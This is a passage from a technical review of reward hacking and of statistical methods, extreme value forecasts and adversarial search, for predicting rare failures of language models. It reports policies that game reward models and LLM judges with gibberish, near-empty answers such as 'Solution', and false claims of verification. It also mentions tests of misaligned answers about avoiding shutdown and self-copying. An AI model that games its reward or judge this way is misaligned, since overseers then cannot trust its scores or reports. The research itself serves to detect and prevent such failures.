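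2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / 0.10²

exceedances. This is roughly 1,570 when the index is near zero, which takes 31,400 prompts at a 5% threshold. For an index near 0.9, like those in the first comparison, it is about 5,700. Zhou's full test is stricter and detects a difference of 0.10 less than half the time with 1,500 exceedances.

Bounded scores caused a different false reading. At the 5% threshold, the four models had indices between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate extremely heavy tails, even though the scores were probabilities and couldn't exceed 1. At the 1% threshold, the estimate for one model was −1.01, because many of its scores were just below the maximum. Zhou then converted each probability s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. After this change, the indices at the 1% threshold were between −0.18 and 0, which no longer indicated heavy tails.

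The choice of threshold can also produce a false result. After the conversion, one pair of models differed by 0.139 at the 3% threshold and passed every other check, but the estimate for one of them changed too much at nearby thresholds. Someone who looked only at the 3% threshold would have reported a difference.

Estimating the tail of a reward model's error is harder, because the tail can differ from prompt to prompt and every output needs a gold label. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate a separate tail index for each prompt from the proxy scores alone, using the 32 highest of 1,024. They use the index to decide how cautiously to select a response, and it varied widely across 500 prompts. But they call a tail heavy when many scores lie close to a fixed maximum, which is almost the reverse of the usual meaning, so their estimates do not show that any reward model has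 a heavy-tailed error.

### A reward that only passes or fails

Many training runs now use a reward of 1 for passing a check and 0 for failing it. The error of such a reward is never larger than 1, so catastrophic Goodhart can't occur. But the reward is still easy to exploit in a way that the tail index can't measure, because a program that tricks the tests gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

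Under the ideal tilt, two outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. If the starting policy solves a problem in 20% of attempts and tricks the tests in 0.01%, about one in 2,000 passing programs is a trick. If it solves a harder problem in only 0.001% of attempts and tricks the tests just as often, about 91% of passing programs are tricks, even though the largest error is the same.

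A reward with many possible values can fail badly even without a heavy tail. The flaw that grew from one in 10,000 outputs to 69% needed an over-score of only half a point. Some developers clip rewards at a maximum, which prevents arbitrarily high scores but leaves errors below the maximum in place. Clipping can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to make a huge loss smaller if the reward stays the same.

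### The tail before training and the tail during it

According to the theory, strong optimisation is dangerous when errors are heavy-tailed, or when they are larger or more variable on bad outputs than on good ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, under the ideal tilt, errors on high-reward outputs matter far more than errors elsewhere. A proxy that is inaccurate on high-reward outputs can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then fail as the divergence grows.

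Checking these conditions before training is much harder, because the evaluator has only the starting policy's outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite sample can rule out a bad tail beyond the values it contains.

The starting tail can be misleading, as it was for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined this reward model's scores for a small Llama model's work on competition mathematics, and found that the top 20% closely followed a normal curve in nine randomly chosen cases. Yet *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trained a policy against the same reward model and obtained gibberish that almost always outscored answers from GPT-5.

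Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of attack with a KL penalty and found that the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Scores from a second reward model, which they used only for monitoring, rose and then fell. They fed the policy's tokens directly to the reward model without the prompt, so an ordinary training run might not reach the same outputs. But the heavy tail came from searching for high rewards, and samples of ordinary answers had shown no sign of it.

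A heavy tail in the starting samples is a good reason to clip or rescale a reward before training on it. A light tail is only weak evidence of safety, and none of these studies used a tail index to predict when a training run would fail.

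## Can extreme value statistics forecast failures at a larger scale?

Extreme value theory can also describe how much worse a model's worst behaviour gets as people send it more queries. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest query in a much larger set.

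### From a yes or no to a probability

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour in question. An evaluator who draws one output for each of a thousand queries, and sees only refusals, cannot tell which queries have higher elicitation probabilities. These may range from one in a billion to one in fifty, and the highest ones help to predict how risky the worst untested query will be.

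Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million becomes a score of −2.6, one in 10,000 becomes −2.2 and one half becomes 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ, called the survival function. The method assumes that log S is close to a straight line for high scores. For many distributions, the maximum of a large number of draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, with location μ and scale s:

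P(maximum > x) = 1 − exp( −exp( −(x − μ)/s ) )

When x is far above μ, the inner exponential ε is tiny, so 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of this probability is then about −(x − μ)/s, which is linear in x. The highest of N scores is about N times as likely as a single score to exceed a very high x, so log S follows the same line, shifted down by log N.

A straight line corresponds to a tail index of zero, but some tails with that index are curved. The normal distribution's log survival function, for example, keeps bending downwards, so a line fits only a short stretch of it. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel form partly by analogy with pretraining scaling laws, which is a reason to try it but doesn't prove that it holds.

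### Extending the line

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each of m evaluation queries and convert it to a score.
2. Keep the ten highest scores, and estimate the survival function at the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit the line log S = a·ψ + b by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. For n queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability. (Jones and colleagues print this formula with the wrong sign in front of b.)

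Suppose an evaluator tests 999 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on the line log S = −5.68ψ − 19.5. The arithmetic is easier with −log p, which is 13.8 for the tenth highest query and 9.2 for the highest. It is divided by 1.5 each time queries become ten times rarer, and extending the line continues this pattern to rarer queries.

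| Number of queries | −log p | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.73 | 6.5% |

A single query can change the forecast greatly. If the highest elicitation probability had been 1 in 1,000 and the other nine had stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 14% instead of 1.7%. Ten scores are also too few to check the straight-line assumption. By the formula that Zhou uses, a tail index estimated from ten scores would have a standard error of about 0.3.

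### How accurate were the forecasts?

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, measuring the probability that each would give one fixed harmful answer, which takes a single run per query. They compared forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries with the true maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

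The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. It therefore extrapolates from typical queries instead of the riskiest ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
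| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, with one output per query (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the results were within one order of magnitude of the truth, compared with 72% over all settings. If the average of 1.7 covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. In that case, the method is usually fairly close, but its forecasts are occasionally too far off to be useful.

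The line's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates can make an unsafe model look safe. The line's advantage depended on having enough data. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 later ones, the two methods had nearly the same error (2.15 for the line and 2.10 for the log-normal fit). With 1,000 evaluation queries and 90,000 later ones, the line's error was 1.21 and the log-normal fit's was 2.51.

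A model can give the same information in many different words, so a fixed answer is a poor proxy for harm. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 outputs per query and counting those that contained a key term. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average log error of only 0.17. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed one half.

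They also tested misaligned choices by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, with up to 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). Extreme value forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was smaller on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, those where no evaluation prompt had raised that probability above one half. On these, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

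None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would require billions of measurements.

### When the line misses the worst queries

An outside test had less favourable results. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts flagged as toxic and measured risk as the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and fitted each line to a sample of 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger.

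Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources, one of which is noise in the ranks. This noise tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten scores. The method assumes that one query in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but the geometric mean of the true rate is nearer one in 1,800. The line therefore rises too fast, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

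Curvature can also make the forecast too high or too low. In a separate analysis of other scores from user conversations, such as reply length, most forecasts were too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum think several of these scores level off near a maximum while the line continues past it.

The most serious error comes from a rare kind of query that is missing from the evaluation set. A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss a kind that makes up 1 in 10,000, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly include it. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. Better curve fitting can't solve this if scores on ordinary queries are of little use for predicting scores on the rare kind.

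Angell and colleagues avoid fitting a line. They take their estimates of the chance of a harmful answer to each query, and calculate the probability that the worst of n new queries will exceed a threshold τ:

P(worst > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Here F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries at or below the threshold. If 1% of them exceed it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. Angell and colleagues tested this on the 7,725 rewordings of their harmful requests, using 30% of them to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

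The result is an estimate, not a guaranteed upper bound. For any threshold above the highest evaluation estimate, F(τ) equals 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however many queries follow. The test was also fairly easy, because randomly splitting the data puts versions of nearly every request on both sides of the split.

### More attempts at the same query

Scale can also mean repeated attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how many of a fixed set of harmful queries will succeed at least once if an attacker keeps trying. They assume that each query has its own success probability θ, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A query survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaged over the Beta distribution,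 the share of queries that survive is roughly

C · N^(−α)

where α is the parameter that governs how many queries have success probabilities near zero, and C is a constant. Feng and colleagues estimate α from the number of successes per query in n attempts, using a Beta-Binomial model that allows for the noise in these counts. They then scale up the observed result:

forecast for N = 1 − (1 − share broken after n) · (n/N)^α

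If 70% of queries have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the 30% that remain shrink by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2, by the thousandth attempt. The forecast is therefore 85%. A larger α means faster growth. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but it contradicts their formula.)

The tests covered 159 queries, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of about 6. A simpler method, which assumes that each query's true success rate equals the observed one, had an average error of 12.04 points. It is less accurate because it treats every query with no success in 100 attempts as impossible to break.

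A single-attempt test can also rank attacks wrongly. One method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. However, the forecasts cover only a tenfold increase in attempts. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values may change with a different set of queries.

### What happens when training changes the model?

These forecasts describe more use of the same model. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they leave robustness to distribution shift for later work. Distribution shift may be manageable for a planned training run, because the developer often knows the training prompts. But the method also requires each query's elicitation probability to stay the same, and training changes it.

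Suppose, in the example with 999 queries, that the proxy reward over-scores the behaviour by 5β on every query. The exponential tilt then multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 148. Even if the forecast of 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 queries was exactly right for the starting policy, the probability under the optimised policy is 72%.

The forecasts could still help predict whether training will come across the behaviour at all. The policy stays close to its starting point for the first few steps, so an evaluator could measure elicitation probabilities on a sample of the training prompts and forecast the chance of at least one occurrence in the early rollouts. Feng and colleagues' formula could give the same forecast for repeated rollouts on each prompt. Neither calculation uses the reward, so neither shows whether the behaviour will spread once it appears. *SimHack* (2026) reports that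 the initial rate of hacking does not determine when hacking takes over, because the rest of the training recipe also matters.

An evaluator could refit the line at successive checkpoints. In the same example, a line through the ten highest scores after training gives 37% for the worst of 100,000 queries. That is far better than 1.7%, but still about half the true figure, because the tilt has curved the tail and a straight line no longer fits it well. A refitted line also describes only the current checkpoint, so forecasting a later one means extrapolating over training as well as over the number of queries. Under the ideal tilt, the log-odds of the behaviour on each query rise linearly with 1/β, so tracking the log-odds of individual queries may work better than tracking the slope of the fitted line. Actual training steps may not follow this path.

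Jones and colleagues propose updating their forecasts as new queries arrive during deployment, but not during training. Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line before and after fine-tuning, and found that the tail can change enormously. They trained a small model, which had been told never to reveal a password, to make its worst failures easier to forecast. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a version without the main safeguard, the forecast also became more accurate, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They did not use an earlier checkpoint to predict a later one, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

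The closest evidence comes from a different measurement, a score described in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) and obtained by probing a model at successive checkpoints. When the model was hacking in fewer than 5% of outputs but had a high score, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 37%. When it was hacking in 15–30% of outputs but had a low score, the later rate was 25%. The score therefore provided information about later hacking beyond the current rate.

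## Does adversarial search find the flaws that training will find?

An extreme value forecast estimates how bad the worst case will be, but doesn't produce an example of it. In adversarial evaluation, the evaluator looks for examples by searching for situations or outputs on which a system fails, rather than testing at random. Reinforcement learning is also a search, for the outputs that score highest. An adversarial search against a reward can therefore show in advance what training will find, but only if the two searches start from similar outputs and look for similar things.

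### Learning where an agent fails

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* to test agents that had learned to control a simulated car or humanoid. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the humanoid failed if it fell over. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator testing at random would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

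Each test ends in a pass or a fail, so a search has almost no information to guide it until some failures have occurred. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track. They trained it on records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often. The search draws many sets of starting conditions at random, runs the agent only from the set with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

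For the median driving agent, this took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing (about 5 instead of 1,000). For the median humanoid agent, it took 3,100 times fewer (about 33 instead of 110,000). Finding a fall took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network, instead of 77 hours.

The same network can supply a proposal distribution for estimating the overall failure rate. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of starting conditions x and f(x) is the chance of failure from them, the proposal with the lowest variance is

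q(x) ∝ p(x) · √f(x)

The number of tests a starting condition gets depends on the square root of its risk, because the same start can lead to a fall in one run and not in the next. If two starts are equally common and one is a hundred times as risky, the riskier one gets ten times as many tests. With this method, 15,000 episodes with the humanoid were enough to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000.

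All this assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to how the final agent fails. That is reasonable when training steadily removes failures, but reward hacking is a failure that training adds, so records from early checkpoints may contain no examples of the hack that later becomes dominant. Uesato and colleagues also searched only among starting conditions that the environment itself produces, so every failure they found could occur in normal use. Searches against reward models usually don't have that restriction.

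### Setting one reward model against another

A simulator can report that a body has fallen, but nothing comparable reports that an essay is bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model instead. They train an adversarial policy to write responses that the reward model under attack scores highly and the other one scores badly. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the other's, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adversarial policy earns

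R₁(y) − λ · R₂(y)

provided that R₁(y) is above the average for the starting policy's responses to that prompt. Otherwise it earns much less. The weight λ is about 10. A response with scores of 1 and −3 then earns 31, while a response with 5 from both reward models earns −45. The search therefore avoids any flaw that the two reward models share, however bad the response is.

Bukharin and colleagues checked the adversarial responses they found by pairing them with ordinary ones. They counted a pair as a success if the target scored the adversarial response higher but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged a larger set. For comparison, the team deliberately overoptimised a policy by training it on the target alone for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

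| Reward model under attack | Adversarial policy, judged by people | Overoptimised policy, judged by people | Adversarial policy, judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 82% |

The attacks exposed a different weakness in each reward model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation. The 24% figure may be low because the gibberish also fooled the language-model judge.

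The overoptimised policy is the better guide to what training finds, and it found much less than the adversarial policy did. In a separate experiment with a simulated gold reward, its responses were often good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. The policies' different objectives help explain this. Once a response clears the threshold, lowering R₂ by one point increases the adversarial policy's reward as much as raising R₁ by ten points. Ordinary training rewards only a higher R₁, which a response can achieve while staying fairly good.

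The flaws that the search found still mattered somewhat for training. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an adversarial response as the rejected one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as before, although their best quality rose only a little. The reward model's RewardBench score barely reflected the change, rising from 83.3 to 84.0.

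Part of this benefit may not depend on the search. A simpler method, which adds responses from unrelated prompts, was also a strong competitor, though training with it was less stable. The full adversarial procedure used three times as much computing time as ordinary training from human feedback.

### Near-empty answers that judges accept

Searching with a fixed list of suspicious outputs takes much less effort. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, got the idea for their list from a training run that had collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct. They then tried ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions, giving the judge the correct reference answer each time.

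| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about newer ones. The more lasting finding is that a judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still accept one with no content. The Qwen judge classified 94.3% of answers correctly on VerifyBench, a benchmark for this task, but accepted the word "Solution" as the answer to 88.6% of problems in a standard mathematics set.

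The results also depend heavily on the exact string. On competition mathematics, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time, so an evaluator who tried only "Solution" would have missed the flaw.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions to a judge's training data, all labelled as incorrect answers. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained with these examples had an average false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.1% for the same model trained without them, and its agreement with people hardly changed. None of the ten test strings was in the added data, so the improvement carried over to similar strings.

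Programs that check answers can have similar gaps. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) automatically generates wrong answers and compares a checker's decisions with those of a stricter one. The method caught wrong answers that deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls had accepted. It also found incomplete answers that math-verify, a widely used checker, accepts. Like the attack with two reward models, it depends on disagreement, so it can't detect a mistake that both checkers make.

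### The judge that failed the probes and survived training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested their judges with 13 types of worthless answer on 471 mathematics problems, and also trained policies against the judges. During training, a rule-based program checked each answer first, and the judge graded only the answers the program rejected. This recovers correct answers in unusual formats, but does not protect against a judge that accepts nonsense. GPT-4o periodically graded a sample of the policy's answers, and its grades served as the gold reward.

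The table shows how often each judge accepted three of the types, and what happened in training.

| Judge | Stray symbols | Gibberish | Claims of authority | Outcome of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5 billion parameters | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | No hacking found |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | Hacking from about step 450 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | No hacking found |
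| xVerify, 3 billion | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | No hacking found |

The first two rows are puzzling. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate. Among the answers that the program rejected, the fine-tuned judge accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Yet the policy trained against it learned to answer with a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish, and its benchmark scores collapsed. Neither happened to the policy trained against the original judge, although that judge accepted gibberish twice as often.

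Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. That explanation fits poorly with the other run, in which the same starting policy found a lone bracket. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure, which also depends on how often the policy writes each pattern. Chance may also have contributed, since there was only one run per judge in this setting.

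An evaluator who predicted hacking for every judge that failed the probes would have made three predictions, two of them false alarms. The correct one wouldn't count as a forecast, because Huang and colleagues took stray symbols and gibberish from the hacked run and built the rest of the probe list around them. The false alarms also depended on the setting. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a different policy against General-Verifier, its scores fell well below their starting level.

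The result for xVerify is more encouraging, since its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's during training. This judge gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning that an answer could influence.

### Starting from the policy's own mistakes

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction. They start with the mistakes the policy already makes and examine which ones the reward favours. Their policies control a robot arm, and the rewards are models that estimate from camera images whether the robot has followed an instruction. In one task, the robot has to open the middle drawer. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

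| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a reward model | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's record of the drawer's position | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement. The reward model, Robometer, also looked accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that made no progress. When compared with wrong-drawer failures alone, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer, and only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

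The exponential tilt explains why both outcomes grew. If q(c) is the share of rollouts with outcome c, then at the start of optimisation

d log q(c) / d(1/β) = (average reward of outcome c) − (average reward of all rollouts)

Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored far above the overall average, so both became more common as other failures became less common. Training on a reward can therefore make a mistake more common even when the reward scores success highest.

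Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no training. The evaluator runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes, scores every rollout and compares the mistake's average reward with that of the rollouts it could replace. In the drawer task, the comparison is with all rollouts. In a second task, the robot has to stack a red cube and sometimes stacks a decoy. The policy chooses a cube by its position, so the comparison is with correct stacks. The test predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced them from 18% to zero in the other two.

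The test predicted growth in five of nine studies and no growth in the other four, and all nine predictions were correct. Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training. Each test used 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. The researchers advise developers to check how a reward scores plausible mistakes relative to other rollouts from the policy it will train.

This evidence is strong by the standards of the field, but it comes from only two tasks, and the mistakes were already common. A sample of 512 rollouts would usually miss a flaw that occurs once in 10,000. The evaluator also has to think of the mistake in advance and work out which rollouts it would replace.

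### Flaws beyond the policy's reach, and beyond the search's

Adversarial search can find flaws that training would almost never encounter. In the attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, a policy wrote ordinary sentences, and a fixed table swapped each token for another before the reward model scored the text. At first, 1.1% of the scrambled responses outscored GPT-5's answers, which gave reinforcement learning some high-scoring responses to learn from, and by the end all 800 did. Random tokens never outscored GPT-5's answers, so the search had found specific patterns. An ordinary policy has no such table and would hardly ever write such text, so ordinary training is unlikely to find the same flaw, although the experiments did not test this.

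Training can fail to find even an exploit as simple as answering with a lone "{". Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from a small model and found 19 that matched any of 14 known patterns of worthless answer, or about 1 in 9,200. In a control run, a policy without deliberately added patterns trained against the fine-tuned judge that the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment had exploited. The control policy produced five such responses in 76,800 samples, and no hacking followed. Huang and colleagues' own run was far larger, with 8,192 responses per step and about 3.7 million by step 450. At a rate of 1 in 9,200, that would include about 400 worthless answers even if reinforcement had not made them more common. A flaw can therefore ruin a long run even if it did no harm in a shorter one.

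Adversarial search can also miss flaws that lie outside what it covers, so flaws may remain even when it finds none. If two reward models share a bias towards flattery, looking for disagreements between them will not reveal it. A list of stray symbols and opening phrases does not cover failures such as a robot opening the wrong drawer. Rewording tests cover only the changes that their designers thought of.

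A successful search proves that a flaw exists, but not that training will reach it. The flaw's existence is reason enough to repair the reward if the repair takes only a thousand extra training pairs. To predict whether training will reach the flaw, the evaluator also needs to know how often the policy produces outputs of that kind. The probability of the one example the search found is a poor substitute, because a policy can usually express the same flaw in many ways. In EleutherAI's test, the log-probability of example exploits was no better than chance at predicting which types of exploit would emerge.

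## Which flaw will training exploit first?

Training can exploit a flaw only if the policy sometimes produces the flawed output and that output is rewarded. Lyu and colleagues therefore based their forecast on each suspect pattern's propensity (the share of the starting policy's responses that show it) and the judge's false-positive rate for it (the share of problems on which the judge accepts it as correct). The product of the two is the pattern's exposure. Multiplying exposure by the number of rollouts in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded responses with that pattern in each early step.

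### Why the most accepted pattern can lose

In one run, the policy sometimes gave two kinds of empty answer. In the first, it asserted that the answer was correct and that certain theorems proved it, and the judge accepted this on 90% of problems. In the second, it claimed that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this on 61%.

A test of the judge alone would rank the appeal to theorems as the bigger danger. But the starting policy wrote it in only 0.59% of responses, compared with 2.13% for the claim about algorithms. With 256 rollouts per step, the expected numbers of rewarded responses are

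appeal to theorems: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4

claim about algorithms: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3

The claim about algorithms had taken hold by step 60, while the appeal to theorems dropped out of the policy's outputs.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the general rule behind this. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω. The share of outputs that show a given pattern then changes by

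propensity × ( average ω among outputs with the pattern − 1 )

This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A pattern can't grow if it appears in no output, however highly the reward would score it. Nobody knows ω until the step is over, so the rule alone can't forecast growth. Exposure therefore uses the judge's false-positive rate in place of ω.

### Fourteen planted flaws

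The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Lyu and colleagues trained gives worthless answers of the known kinds only about once in 9,200 responses, so they added these flaws deliberately. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers to mathematics problems, after replacing some of them with 14 kinds of worthless answer. They made three starting policies this way, and each kind made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third.

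The rotation makes this a causal test. A judge has the same false-positive rate for a pattern whichever policy it grades, so if training exploits different patterns in the three policies, the judge alone can't explain the difference.

Lyu and colleagues measured false-positive rates on 471 problems, and propensities from 4,000 responses per starting policy and difficulty level. They recorded every exposure before training. The 36 main runs used seven judges:

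- 24 runs combined four judges, the three starting policies, and either hard or easy problems.
- Nine runs tested three more judges on hard problems.
- Three control runs used policies with nothing planted.

The judge's verdict was the only reward. Every ten steps, the researchers drew 200 responses and measured the share that showed a given pattern and were wrong, but that the judge accepted. They called a pattern exploited once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

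### What training exploited

Of the 21 runs with planted patterns and hard problems, 12 ended in exploitation. None of the 12 runs on easy problems or the three controls did. The table compares four ways of predicting the result. The AUC measures how well each score separates the exploited patterns from the rest, and it covers the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Score | Runs in which it named the first pattern exploited | AUC |
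|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's ordinary accuracy | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

Exposure has only a slightly higher AUC than the false-positive rate, because most patterns in most runs were poor candidates by either measure. Its lead is large on the harder task of predicting which pattern will take hold first. In five of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. Choosing the judge with the best ordinary accuracy would not have helped. Ordinary accuracy had an AUC below 0.5, so exploitation was, if anything, more common with the more accurate judges.

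These results also help explain why, in Huang and colleagues' work, a policy hacked a fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate judge it was fine-tuned from. The two judges accepted "stray symbols" at similar average rates, but the fine-tuned one accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same three policies against each judge on hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

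The 12 runs are less independent than they look, because they share three starting policies. Two further sets of runs provide a stricter test.

### Predictions for a patched judge and for pairs of flaws

Lyu and colleagues repeated an earlier run in each of four tests, adding a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might after finding a loophole. Two of the rules blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and training exploited the same pattern as before. The other two blocked the pattern that training had exploited in the earlier run. In one of these runs, training switched to the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the researchers predicted a fake system message, but training exploited the claim about algorithms, which ranked third by exposure. Blocking the previously exploited pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run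 and 20 in the other, so patching the most exposed flaw gains little time if others are almost as exposed.

They did six more runs, each with its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

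| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math, 1.5 billion parameters | Claim about algorithms | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
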